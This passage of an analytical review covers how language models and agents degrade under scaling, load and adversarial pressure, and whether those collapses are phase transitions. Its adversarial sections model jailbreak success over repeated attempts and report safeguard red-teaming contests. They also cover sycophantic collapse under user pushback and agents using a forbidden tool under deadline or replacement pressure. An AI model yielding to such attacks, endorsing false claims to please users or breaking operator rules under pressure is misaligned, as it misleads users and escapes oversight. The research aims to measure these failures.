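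The scoring explains part of this contrast, since a model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still misses about 50. The instructions also differ in difficulty. A model can add a required word almost anywhere, but a sentence count depends on the whole text. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given a single instruction, included the required keywords 98% of the time and wrote the set number of sentences 73% of the time. If failures were independent, it would follow all ten instructions in a prompt 82% of the time when each was as easy as the keyword instruction, and 4% of the time when each was as hard as the sentence count.

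In Vasileva's test, the average success rate per constraint fell from about 72% with one constraint to 41% with eight, and the chance of meeting all eight was 5.7%. The fitted curve for meeting every constraint is almost exactly exponential decay. Each added constraint removes about 31% of the remaining successes, so the decline is rapid but has no threshold. Vasileva nevertheless calls the growing gap between this curve and the per-constraint curve a phase transition.

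Vasileva also concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, because the average correlation between pairs was only 0.07. Eight independent constraints at 41% each would all be met only 0.08% of the time, but the pooled success rate of 5.7% could still be consistent with independence because it averages strong and weak models. For example, the average would be 5.7% if two of the 15 models met all eight constraints 43% of the time and the others never did.

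The load that instructions place on a model depends on how often they apply as well as how many there are, even when they are all of the same kind. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, had GPT-4o mini copy meaningless text while replacing certain words with others. The model could handle 37 or 38 replacement rules with 95% accuracy, but only about half as many when every word needed replacing.

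### Too many tools

Agents face a related problem when they choose from a long list of tools. In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) increased the list from about 49 tools to 741 by adding irrelevant ones. On simple requests, GPT-4o's accuracy in calling the right tool correctly ranged from 94% at best to about 75% at worst, while Llama 3.1 70B's ranged from 93% to about 20%. The longest list filled 120,000 tokens, so these losses reflect both more choices and a longer input.

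Smaller increases do less harm. *HumanMCP* (2026) reports that three small models lost about 10 percentage points when the number of tools rose from 10 to 100. In *Toolshed* (2024), accuracy stayed at 97–100% from 1 tool to 128. Newer models also degrade less. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues raised the number of irrelevant tools from zero to a full set of more than 300. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got markedly worse, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely kept their performance.

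Showing an agent only the tools that seem relevant, to avoid overloading it, can reduce the number of tasks it completes. Gemini 3 Flash completed 55% of Li and colleagues' tasks when it could see every tool, 28% when a search program picked the 60 most relevant, and 13% when it picked 30. Many tasks needed a preparatory step, such as unblocking a contact before sending a message, and the search could miss the tool for that step. Short lists work better when a request needs only one tool. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time from short lists of varying length and 87.1% from a fixed list of five.

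### Why delays grow so quickly near full capacity

The simplest model of a busy service has one server that handles requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, λ per second on average. The time each takes also varies randomly, and the server can complete μ per second on average. Utilisation, the share of time the server is busy, is ρ = λ/μ.

Let *W* be the average time from a request's arrival to its completion. A new request finds *L* others in the system on average and has to wait for them before its own turn, so *W* = (*L* + 1)/μ. Little's law, a general result about queues, says that *L* = λ*W*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

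*W* = 1/(μ − λ) = (1/μ) × 1/(1 − ρ)

The average request takes 1/μ seconds on an idle server. The total delay is twice that at 50% utilisation, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. At 100% or more, the queue has no stable length and tends to keep growing.

This curve is smooth, but a time limit can make the change more abrupt. The table assumes that requests take an average of five seconds on an idle server.

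| Utilisation | Average time | Requests that take over a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 seconds | 0.2% |
| 80% | 25 seconds | 9% |
| 90% | 50 seconds | 30% |
| 95% | 100 seconds | 55% |
| 99% | 500 seconds | 89% |

If users give up after waiting a minute, a service that mostly works at 80% utilisation will mostly fail at 95%. Real language-model servers process many requests together, so the exact figures differ, but delays still rise steeply near full capacity.

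### When the memory for stored context runs out

A language model computes a set of internal values for each token it reads. Servers keep these values in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole context again for every new token. The cache also saves work between an agent's calls, because each call repeats most of the previous one. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied coding sessions in which the median prompt had 25,600 tokens and about 98% of prompt tokens were repeated from the previous call.

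The cache on Lu and colleagues' server could hold about 1.09 million tokens for reuse, enough for roughly 43 prompts of median length. When such a cache is full, the server discards the context that has gone unused the longest. If the agent that was using that context returns, the server has to process the agent's entire history again.

This can cause a sudden loss of cached context. Suppose a cache holds 40 conversations of equal size, and 40 agents return in a fixed order. Each agent's context is still in the cache when it returns. If a 41st agent joins, the server always discards the context of the agent due back next, so every agent returns to find its context gone. Real agents return less regularly, so the drop is less abrupt. On Lu and colleagues' server, the share of prompt tokens found in the cache declined from 95% to 80% as active conversations accumulated, then fell to about 30%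 when their combined context reached roughly twice the size of the cache.

A temporary surge can push a server over this edge and keep it there after the surge ends. Lu and colleagues started with 3.3 new sessions per minute, which used only a twelfth of the server's capacity for processing prompts. The server recovered within twenty minutes when new sessions rose by 33% for ten minutes. But when they doubled for ten minutes, it did not recover in the remaining hour, even though the rate had returned to normal. The median wait for the first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60 seconds.

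The server stayed overloaded because slow responses kept sessions open for longer. With more sessions competing for the cache, more of them lost their context, and reprocessing it slowed responses further. Prompt processing rose more than tenfold with the same number of arrivals, so low utilisation before the surge did not indicate the risk. In a similar experiment with a burst of short sessions, Lu and colleagues ended the sessions left over from the burst, and service recovered within two minutes. This is strong evidence that the accumulated sessions sustained the failure.

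The failure looked more severe when measured by goodput, a measure of useful work, than by completed calls. After the larger surge, the server completed 80% as many calls as it did without a surge. But its goodput for sessions that arrived after the surge was only 17 sessions per hour, compared with 138 without a surge.

### Retries that keep a service down

Engineers call a failure metastable if a temporary shock causes it and the system's own behaviour keeps it going after the shock has ended. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) distinguishes failures that add work from failures that reduce capacity. The best-known way of adding work is a retry storm, in which users or programs resend requests that have taken too long. Losing the cache reduces capacity because each call then takes more processing.

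Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, produced retry storms on a server running vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Requests normally arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, but for 107 seconds they arrived at 270%. The surge left a backlog of about 182 seconds of work. With 40% of its capacity free afterwards, the server should have cleared the backlog in about 455 seconds, and when clients did not retry, service recovered after 480 to 540 seconds.

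When clients instead gave up after two minutes and retried up to three times, none of the new requests made in the 12 minutes after the surge ever received a complete answer, although they arrived at the same 60% of capacity. Four attempts per request amount to 240% of capacity, so the retries alone could keep the server overloaded. Retries could not sustain an overload if normal demand were below 25% of capacity, because the server could keep up even if every request arrived four times.

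Stopping work on abandoned attempts helped, but only 12–38% of later requests got an answer. Many retries reached the front of the queue less than half a second before they too timed out. When Zhang and Wang instead connected each retry to the work already under way for the same request, every request got an answer, though some were late. This supports the view that duplicated work kept the service down.

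Retries do more damage when many clients send them at the same moment. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes agents that all wait one second after a provider's error and then retry together, which repeatedly exhausts the provider's request limit. It recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding some randomness to the wait so that clients retry at different times.

According to *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), metastable failures are rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. The evidence here for language-model services comes from controlled experiments, which show that such failures can happen but not how often they cause outages at AI companies.

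An agent can fail a task because of a few seconds of downtime if it doesn't retry. Li and colleagues found that agents often abandoned a task after a temporary tool error instead of retrying, and that GPT-5 was especially prone to this. However, too many retries can keep a service down.

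## Do models give way suddenly under adversarial pressure?

In most of the tests so far, nobody was trying to make the model fail. An adversary can disturb the input more, make more attempts, or keep pressing within one conversation. Under all three kinds of pressure, single answers usually flip at a definite point, but averages across many answers mostly change gradually.

### Larger disturbances to the input

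Researchers first studied this in image-recognition programs. They added increasing amounts of noise or blur to photographs and measured how accuracy fell. They also found that a change designed to mislead a program could work even when it was too small for a person to notice, whereas random noise had to be much stronger.

Typos are a close equivalent for language models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compared scores at typo rates of 0, 10, 40 and 70%, and found that they declined continuously, faster on some tasks than others. The Qwen models' scores on maths problems fell from around 40 with clean text to around 27 at the 70% rate. Their scores on a reading test fell from over 50 to about 45 at the 10% rate, but barely changed on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. These averages could hide sharp drops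 on individual questions. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tested inputs with between 1 and 16 misspelled tokens, and found that larger models kept more of their accuracy.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) fitted a stretched exponential to the decline under noise of embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An exponent of 1 in this formula gives exponential decay. Wrong characters gave an exponent of 0.96, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, so each one seems to do its damage independently. Missing words gave 1.18 (margin of error 1.03 to 1.33), so that decline is probably a little steeper than exponential. An exponent above 1 implies that the first missing words do less harm than exponential decay predicts and later ones do more, but the researchers conclude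 the opposite, that the first few do disproportionate damage.

Typos do far more harm when someone selects the worst ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested this on 200 decisions in Portuguese by a model called Laya. In a fine-tuned version, one worst-case typo changed 27.5% of the decisions, two changed 59% and three changed 77.5%. In the original version, the figures were 69%, 88% and 96%. The share of unchanged decisions in that version fell almost exponentially, with each typo changing between 61% and 69% of those that remained. Each decision flips at a particular number of typos, so the slope again comes from averaging across decisions.

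A small drop in average accuracy can still break a guarantee. A company might act only on a model's decisions above a confidence threshold, which it set on clean text so that 95% of those decisions would be right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found that random typos that lowered overall accuracy by a few points were enough to push the accuracy of the accepted decisions below that target.

### Success against the number of attempts

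An attacker who fails can try again. Suppose each attempt at a particular request gets past the model's refusals with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1%, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time within 10 attempts and 63% of the time within 100. The model's chance of having resisted every attempt decays exponentially, as an agent's chance of success does when its error rate per step is constant.

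An average over many requests behaves differently, because some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests that the model still resists after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over that range:

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1)

| Attempts | Still resisting if *p* is 50% for every request | Still resisting if *p* is spread evenly |
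|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | practically none | 1% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.1% |

The average value of *p* is 50% in both columns. When *p* varies, the easy requests succeed first and the hard ones remain. After *k* failures, the next attempt succeeds with an average probability of 1/(*k* + 2), which falls from 50% at the start to about 1% after 100 failures, even though the model has not become more resistant to any request. A mixture of easy and hard tasks flattened METR's curves in the same way.

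The last column is close to a power law, in which multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides the resisting share by the same factor. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) investigated the origin of such curves using data from other researchers' repeated attempts to get Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B to comply with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the model's resistance fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across requests followed a power law for every model except Llama.

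Their explanation depends only on the requests with a very small *p*. After *k* attempts, the model still resists most requests with *p* below about 1/*k*. If the density of requests near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), then the share with *p* below 1/*k* is proportional to *k*^(−*b*), which is the power law. An even spread has *b* = 1. If *b* is ½, very resistant requests are more common, and ten times as many attempts cut the resisting share only to about a third. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average cannot follow a power law without such a tail of resistant requests. Llama had no such tail. The attackers got every request past it within their budget, so its average resistance fell faster than any power law.

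Long-run forecasts therefore depend on the requests that testers know least about. A request that has failed 1,000 times might have a success rate of one in 10,000, or of zero. If some requests can never succeed, the curve levels off at the share of such requests instead of continuing towards zero. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but an attacker who learns from failures would raise *p* over successive attempts.

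### What system cards report

A low success rate for single attempts doesn't show how well a model withstands repeated ones. If every request has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt, an attacker who tries each request 100 times will get about 63% of the requests through. If 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do, repeated attempts won't raise the share above 1%. Readers can distinguish these cases only if the system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model, includes results for repeated attempts.

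Not all models give way suddenly under adversarial pressure. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives scores for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, but does not show how those scores change over repeated attempts.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 reports attempts to get past the safeguards against cyberattacks. A public contest, which used Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, had received about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Two succeeded, each on a single task, and none produced a method that worked across tasks. In a smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself, all 2,000 attempts failed. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.15% per attempt, which would give 1,000 attempts a 78% chance of at least one success.

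A count of attempts is also a poor measure of pressure, because attackers differ widely in skill. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single harmful questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of agent work, but not reliably to finish a long task. The contestants were also at a disadvantage because they could not automate their attacks heavily or rewind a conversation after a block.

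### Arguing with a model for many turns

Persistence within one conversation differs from repeated separate attempts because the earlier turns stay in the model's context. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a user who is sincerely mistaken and objects to every correction. The tests used 100 questions that assume a false fact and 100 that assume a stereotype. Each conversation lasted up to 25 turns and ended early if the model "collapsed", meaning it endorsed the false claim as a general truth. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model had collapsed by each turn.

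| Model | Question assumes | 5 turns | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | False fact | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | False fact | 50% | 76% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | False fact | 42% | 62% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | False fact | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stereotype | 41% | 54% | 57% | 60% | 62% |
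| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Stereotype | 30% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stereotype | 9% | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Stereotype | 0% | 10% | 12% | 18% | 20% |

The false-fact figures include the few questions (2% to 8% for these models) that the model never answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the simulated user and the judge, which may have biased its own results.

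Most of these curves rise quickly and then flatten. On false facts, Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed in 42% of conversations in the first five turns, but in only 7% of those that remained in the last five. Differences in question difficulty alone can produce this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the exception, collapsed in 51% of conversations in the first five turns and in 86% of the remaining ones in the next five, so its risk must have risen on at least some questions.

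Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, also found that the risk changes during a conversation. Nine models answered questions from 39 academic subjects and then faced up to eight challenges to each correct answer. In a test set of 140 conversations, 88 contained a wrong answer, and the first one came at turn 5.7 on average. With a constant hazard rate and the same number of failures, the average would be about turn 3.9. A mix of easy and hard questions would lower that average further, so the risk probably rose within conversations, unless the later challenges were harder to resist.

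They also report that a sudden change in the user's topic raises the risk of failure, while change that accumulates over the conversation lowers it. The second claim is doubtful, because they found that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed early, after a median of 4.2 turns.

The same number of turns can also put different amounts of pressure on a model. When Tang and colleagues replaced the simulated user with fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false-fact questions within five turns, compared with 50% when the user responded to the model's answers.

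### Does one conversation flip at a single point?

In one of these conversations, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by their metal. It held firmly to this at turn 9, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user that the lights use weight sensors. To see what happens before a collapse, Tang and colleagues had the judge score each reply from 4 (rejects the false claim) to 0 (endorses it).

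The judge also flagged replies in which the model had stopped giving the right answer but had not yet endorsed the wrong one. The published counts for the four models in the table imply that about 30% of the conversations that started correctly but later collapsed included such a reply. In the rest, the model went straight from giving the right answer, perhaps with concessions, to endorsing the wrong one.

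Partial weakening was common but did not reliably lead to collapse. In all 26 false-fact conversations where Claude Sonnet 5 held out for the full 25 turns, its score dropped sharply or stayed low for at least two turns. GPT-5.6 Terra showed the same weakening in 31 of the 35 conversations where it held out. A model can therefore weaken and recover several times.

A model under pressure often changes its answer without changing its written reasoning. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), Qwen3-32B faced eight rounds of pushback on general-knowledge questions. It abandoned 12% of its correct answers with its thinking mode on, compared with 30% with thinking off. In about half of the cases with thinking on, the reasoning still reached the right answer in the round where the final answer first became wrong. With thinking off, this happened about 13% of the time.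 These mismatches occurred from the first round through the eighth, and no single round triggered them. Tang and colleagues similarly found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of collapses, depending on the model and question type.

This is good evidence that a model's answer can flip without a gradual loss of knowledge. It is weaker evidence for Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the model "chooses to please a user", because the model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

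SPINE ends each conversation at the first collapse, so it cannot show whether the model would have returned to the right answer. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) counts both the turn at which a model first gives way and how often it reverses itself over five turns. We need the second count to tell a lasting change from a brief one, which helps determine whether these models are bistable.

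### Breaking rules under pressure at work

Agents can also face pressure from the task itself, such as a deadline or a threat to replace them. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a job and two tools for completing it. The instructions forbade one tool and described the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error. The agent first worked without added pressure, then received up to 12 messages of increasing severity. For example, the time-pressure messages shortened the deadline from more than six months to less than an hour. A run ended if the agent used the forbidden tool, which was simulated.

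The agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of runs without added pressure and 46.9% at the highest pressure level. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate nearly reached its maximum by the fourth message, while GPT-4o's rose in a roughly straight line. When asked directly whether the tool was allowed, the models answered that it was not in over 99% of cases.

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that pressure erodes safety, but the totals would rise even if pressure had no effect, because each message gives the agent another chance to break the rule. The last column below shows what the total would be if the agent broke the rule at its initial rate at all 13 levels, including the one without pressure.

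| Model | No added pressure | By the highest level | Predicted from extra chances alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | over 99% |

Of all 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly exceeded the prediction. GPT-4o matched it almost exactly, and its average breaking point, level 5.8, is also close to the 5.3 that a constant risk would give. The low totals for other models don't prove that pressure had no effect on them, because scenarios differ. A model that breaks the rule at once in a few scenarios and almost never in the others would also fall short of the prediction.

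The timing suggests that the messages mattered. More than 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a pressure message, without another try at the permitted tool. But this doesn't show that harsher messages worked better than mild ones. A control group that received 12 equally mild messages would separate the effect of rising pressure from that of repeated prompting and errors.

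One forbidden call ends the run, so the scores also cannot show whether an agent approached the violation gradually. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) uses a graded scale that could show this. The scale distinguishes an agent that looks for an exception to a rule from one that breaks the rule and gives a weak or apologetic excuse.

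## Are these collapses phase transitions?

Several studies call a collapse in AI performance a phase transition. In physics, the term requires a change that becomes perfectly sharp as the system grows without limit, so a steep drop alone doesn't qualify. The studies that apply the term to language models failing at harder tasks have not shown this sharpening, and some say they don't use the term in the physics sense. But some of the problems given to models do have true phase transitions, and the text that small models generate may have one too.

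### Control parameters, order parameters and critical points

Iron is a standard example of a phase transition. Its atoms act like tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours, while heat disrupts this alignment. Iron can stay magnetised on its own below about 770°C, its critical point, but not above it. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that an experimenter varies, and magnetisation is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two states.

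Phase transitions can be continuous or abrupt. As iron is heated, its magnetisation falls to zero without a jump, although the curve of magnetisation against temperature becomes infinitely steep at the critical point. Boiling is abrupt. At 100°C and normal pressure, density drops by a factor of about 1,600 as water turns to steam, and the two can exist side by side. Physicists usually reserve "critical point" for the continuous kind, but papers on AI use it for almost any threshold.

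A true phase transition, with a jump or an infinite slope, can occur only in an infinite system. A finite magnet has a finite number of arrangements of its atoms, and the probability of each arrangement changes smoothly with temperature. Its average magnetisation is a finite sum of smooth curves, so it must be smooth too. A piece of iron has so many atoms that nobody could measure how it differs from an infinite system, but a puzzle with 20 objects is much too small to treat as infinite.

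### Does the drop sharpen as the system grows?

Physicists therefore compare systems of different sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. Suppose, for example, that *n* independent parts each give the right answer with probability *p*, and the majority decides. Near *p* = ½, the share of right answers typically varies by about 1/(2√*n*) from one vote to the next. The majority's chance of being right therefore rises from 10% to 90% over a range of *p* about 1.28/√*n* wide.

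| Parts | *p* = 45% | 49% | 50% | 51% | 55% | Width of the 10–90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 16% | 42% | 50% | 58% | 84% | 12.8 points |
| 10,001 | about 0% | 2% | 50% | 98% | about 100% | 1.3 points |
| 1,000,001 | about 0% | about 0% | 50% | about 100% | about 100% | 0.13 points |

All three curves cross at *p* = ½, and they become practically identical when plotted against (*p* − ½)√*n*. Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, give the general form:

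*F* ∝ *L*^(−λ) *f*((*T* − *T*c) *L*^(1/ν))

Here *F* is the measured property, *L* the size, *T* the control parameter and *T*c its critical value. The function *f* has the same shape at every size. As the size grows, λ sets how the height of the curve changes and ν sets how fast the transition narrows. For the majority vote, with *n* as the size, λ is 0 and ν is 2.

In a task that fails at the first error, the error rate it can tolerate shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, but the 90-to-10 ratio, measured in error rate, stays at about 22. By contrast, the ratio in the majority vote falls from 1.29 with 101 parts to 1.03 with 10,001, and it keeps approaching 1. Independent errors that accumulate therefore produce no phase transition at any fixed error rate, however steep the success curve looks. In the vote, the drop sharpens even though the parts have no influence on one another,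 so sharpening alone would not prove that a model's errors spread.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out three checks for a phase transition. As the system gets larger, the curves should sharpen and fluctuations near the threshold should keep growing instead of levelling off. The curves of the Binder cumulant should also cross at the same point for every system size. The cumulant equals 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩/(3⟨*m*²⟩²), where *m* is the order parameter and the brackets mean an average over many runs. A smooth crossover, which stays rounded however large the system gets, fails these checks.

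Systems that appear to have tipping points can fail tests for a phase transition. In Schelling's model of segregation, households move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) found that the Binder curves for three grid sizes never crossed and that the apparent threshold kept drifting. The change became broader, not sharper, as each household considered more neighbours.

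### A real transition in the problems themselves

Random 3-SAT, a type of Boolean satisfiability problem, has a true threshold. The solver must satisfy a list of three-part clauses, such as "A or not B or C", all at once. The control parameter is the number of clauses per variable, the order parameter is the share of random problems that have a solution, and the system size is the number of variables.

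A random assignment satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, so a problem with *n* variables and *m* clauses has 2ⁿ(7/8)^*m* solutions on average. As *n* grows, this average shrinks towards zero if *m*/*n* exceeds ln 2/ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The actual threshold is lower, near 4.27, because a few problems with very many solutions inflate the average. Mathematicians have proved that the drop in solvability becomes arbitrarily sharp as the number of variables grows.

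Search effort peaks near the same point. A typical solver program guesses a value, works out the consequences and backtracks when it finds a contradiction. Most guesses lead to a solution when there are few clauses, while contradictions appear early and shorten the search when there are many. Near the threshold there are few solutions, if any, and the solver may make many more guesses before it detects a bad one.

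In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five language models across this range on about 5,000 problems. In one version, the model had to choose a menu that, for each guest, included a dish they liked or left out one they disliked. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well with few or many clauses, but their accuracy dropped to about 10% in the hard region between. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones. The other models also did better on problems with more solutions, whereas R1's accuracy barely depended on the number of solutions.

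Accuracy recovers beyond the threshold even though those problems have more clauses, which is good evidence that difficulty depends on more than problem length. But almost none of those problems has a solution, so a model that always answered "no solution" would also score well. The experiment doesn't show a transition in the models. It used at most ten variables, which blurs the threshold in solvability and leaves at most 1,024 assignments to check. To test for a transition in a model's performance, researchers would have to check whether its accuracy changes more sharply as the number of variables grows.

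### Repetition and nonsense at different temperatures

The best evidence for a phase transition in language models themselves concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At low temperatures, small models tend to repeat themselves, and at high temperatures they write nonsense. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima argue in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024, revised 2026) that a phase transition separates these two behaviors.

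They generated thousands of texts with a 160-million-parameter model, labelled each word by its part of speech, and measured how the correlation between proper nouns changed with the distance between them. At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero, so distant parts of the text stayed related. At 1.6, it decayed quickly. At 1, it followed a power law, falling by the same factor each time the distance grew tenfold.

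They used text length as the system size. The total correlation kept growing in proportion to length at temperatures below about 1, but levelled off above it. Finite-size scaling requires this kind of evidence. They found similar results in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and in five other languages. The pattern appeared after about a hundred training steps.

Other studies of temperature give less clear results. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports apparent transitions at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5, but describes the second as more like a crossover. The second also appeared in a simple model that picks words by their overall frequency and ignores context. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (Sun and Haghighat, 2025) reports one transition as temperature changes and another as the number of parameters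 changes.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, show that a power law is weak evidence of a critical point. They generated text from an artificial grammar in which phrases branch into words, forming a tree, and found power laws at every temperature they tested. If each branch between two words multiplies their correlation by *q*, any *q* between 0 and 1 gives a power law, because words *r* places apart are typically about 2 log₂ *r* branches apart, and so have a correlation of about *q*^(2 log₂ *r*), which equals *r*^(2 log₂ *q*).

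This result weakens one part of Nakaishi and colleagues' case but doesn't explain why total correlation grew in proportion to text length only at low temperatures. Kühn and Rosenow say real models could still have a transition. A different artificial language, whose rules depend on context, seems to have one, according to *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026).

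Even if the temperature transition is real, it explains little about the failures in earlier sections, because operators choose the temperature and harder tasks don't change it. Nakaishi and colleagues also note that some modern models rarely repeat themselves even at low temperatures, perhaps because repetition would appear only in texts much longer than people need.

### Do the claims about AI failure meet the standard?

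Song and Cai, whose agents lost track of a simulated puzzle, use the language of phase transitions "only as an operational framework". Their control parameters are the number of things to track and how strongly the permitted actions depend on the current state. Their order parameter is the success rate. They define a "finite-grid phase transition" as a large enough drop from high to low success between neighbouring test settings. As in the earlier examples, a gradual decline can therefore qualify if the settings are far apart.

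In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang and colleagues borrow the term "phase transition" by analogy with freezing water. They report that accuracy on their logic problems stays fairly stable and then drops abruptly within one or more "critical intervals" of difficulty. They base the term on how abrupt the drops are, but abruptness alone does not distinguish a phase transition from a smooth crossover. They tested models with different numbers of parameters, but do not base the term on evidence that the intervals narrow as models grow.

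Hou and colleagues offer an actual physical model for the "accuracy cliff" they found in repetitive tasks. It treats each of the *N* positions in an answer as a tiny magnet that points up if the position is right and down if it is wrong. A field *h* pushes every position towards being right, while random couplings make some pairs tend to agree and others tend to differ. If the couplings are weak and have variance *J*², then approximately

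ln(success) = −*N* ln(1 + e^(−2*h*)) − (*J*²/4) *N*(*N* − 1)(1 − tanh⁴ *h*)

The first term alone gives exponential decay. The second grows with the square of *N* and produces the cliff. But the standard version of this model divides the variance by *N*, so the total influence on each position stays about the same as the system grows. The second term is then proportional to *N* − 1, so success again decays exponentially.

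Exact calculations for up to 19 positions confirm that the standard version has no cliff. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the cliff comes from their assumption about the couplings and call it a finite-size crossover. The model shows how interacting errors could produce a steep drop, but not that a language model's errors interact this way.

Hou and colleagues also plotted all 19 success curves against length divided by each curve's 50% length. The curves fell within a common band, which resembles the result physicists look for in finite-size scaling. But this rescaling makes every curve pass through 50% at the same point, and the curves' widths still differ significantly. Hou and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence of a universal law.

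### What would count as the size of a language model?

Bi and colleagues argue against using parameter count, the obvious measure of size, because changing a network's width, depth or parameter count creates a different system instead of enlarging the same one. They tested grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. The task was addition on a clock with *p* hours. They kept the network fixed, used *p* as the size, and varied the share of sums in the training data. As *p* increased, the transition sharpened and fluctuations grew instead of levelling off. The curves for different values of *p* crossed at a share of about 0.4. This is good evidence for a phase transition in learning, but not for one in how a trained model fails.

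The closest test of failure under stress used image classifiers. Seidler and Abel added noise to pictures and found that the drop in accuracy narrowed as networks grew. Its width was roughly proportional to parameter count to the power −0.27, so a thousandfold increase in size narrowed the drop by a factor of about six. The result is suggestive, but the smallest networks did badly even at their best, and the objection to parameter count as a measure of size applies here too.

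Context length is another candidate. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives a transition in attention as the number of tokens *n* grows, at an attention strength that increases with log *n*. In a simplified case, one relevant token competes with *n* ordinary ones and has *n*^*x* times the weight of each, so its share of the attention is 1/(1 + *n*^(1 − *x*)). When *x* increases from 0.9 to 1.1, that share rises from 33% to 67% with a thousand ordinary tokens and from 20% to 80% with a million. But in a finished model, the relevant token's advantage doesn't grow with the text, so its share declines gradually as the input gets longer, as in the earlier example of attention spread over more tokens.

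For groups of agents, the natural measure of size is the number of agents. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed copies of a small model on a square grid, where each repeatedly chose yes or no after seeing its four neighbours' answers. For one of the three models tested, fluctuations grew with grid size at almost exactly the rate known from a standard model of magnets. But the match was a coincidence, because its agents hardly responded to their neighbours and agreed only because they shared a bias towards one answer. De Nobili concludes that all three models showed crossovers, not phase transitions.

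*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which some traders spread harmful information. The share of harmful traders that caused a collapse half the time fell from 4.7% with 100 traders to 2.2% with 2,000. If this trend continued in larger markets, the threshold would approach zero instead of settling at a critical value.

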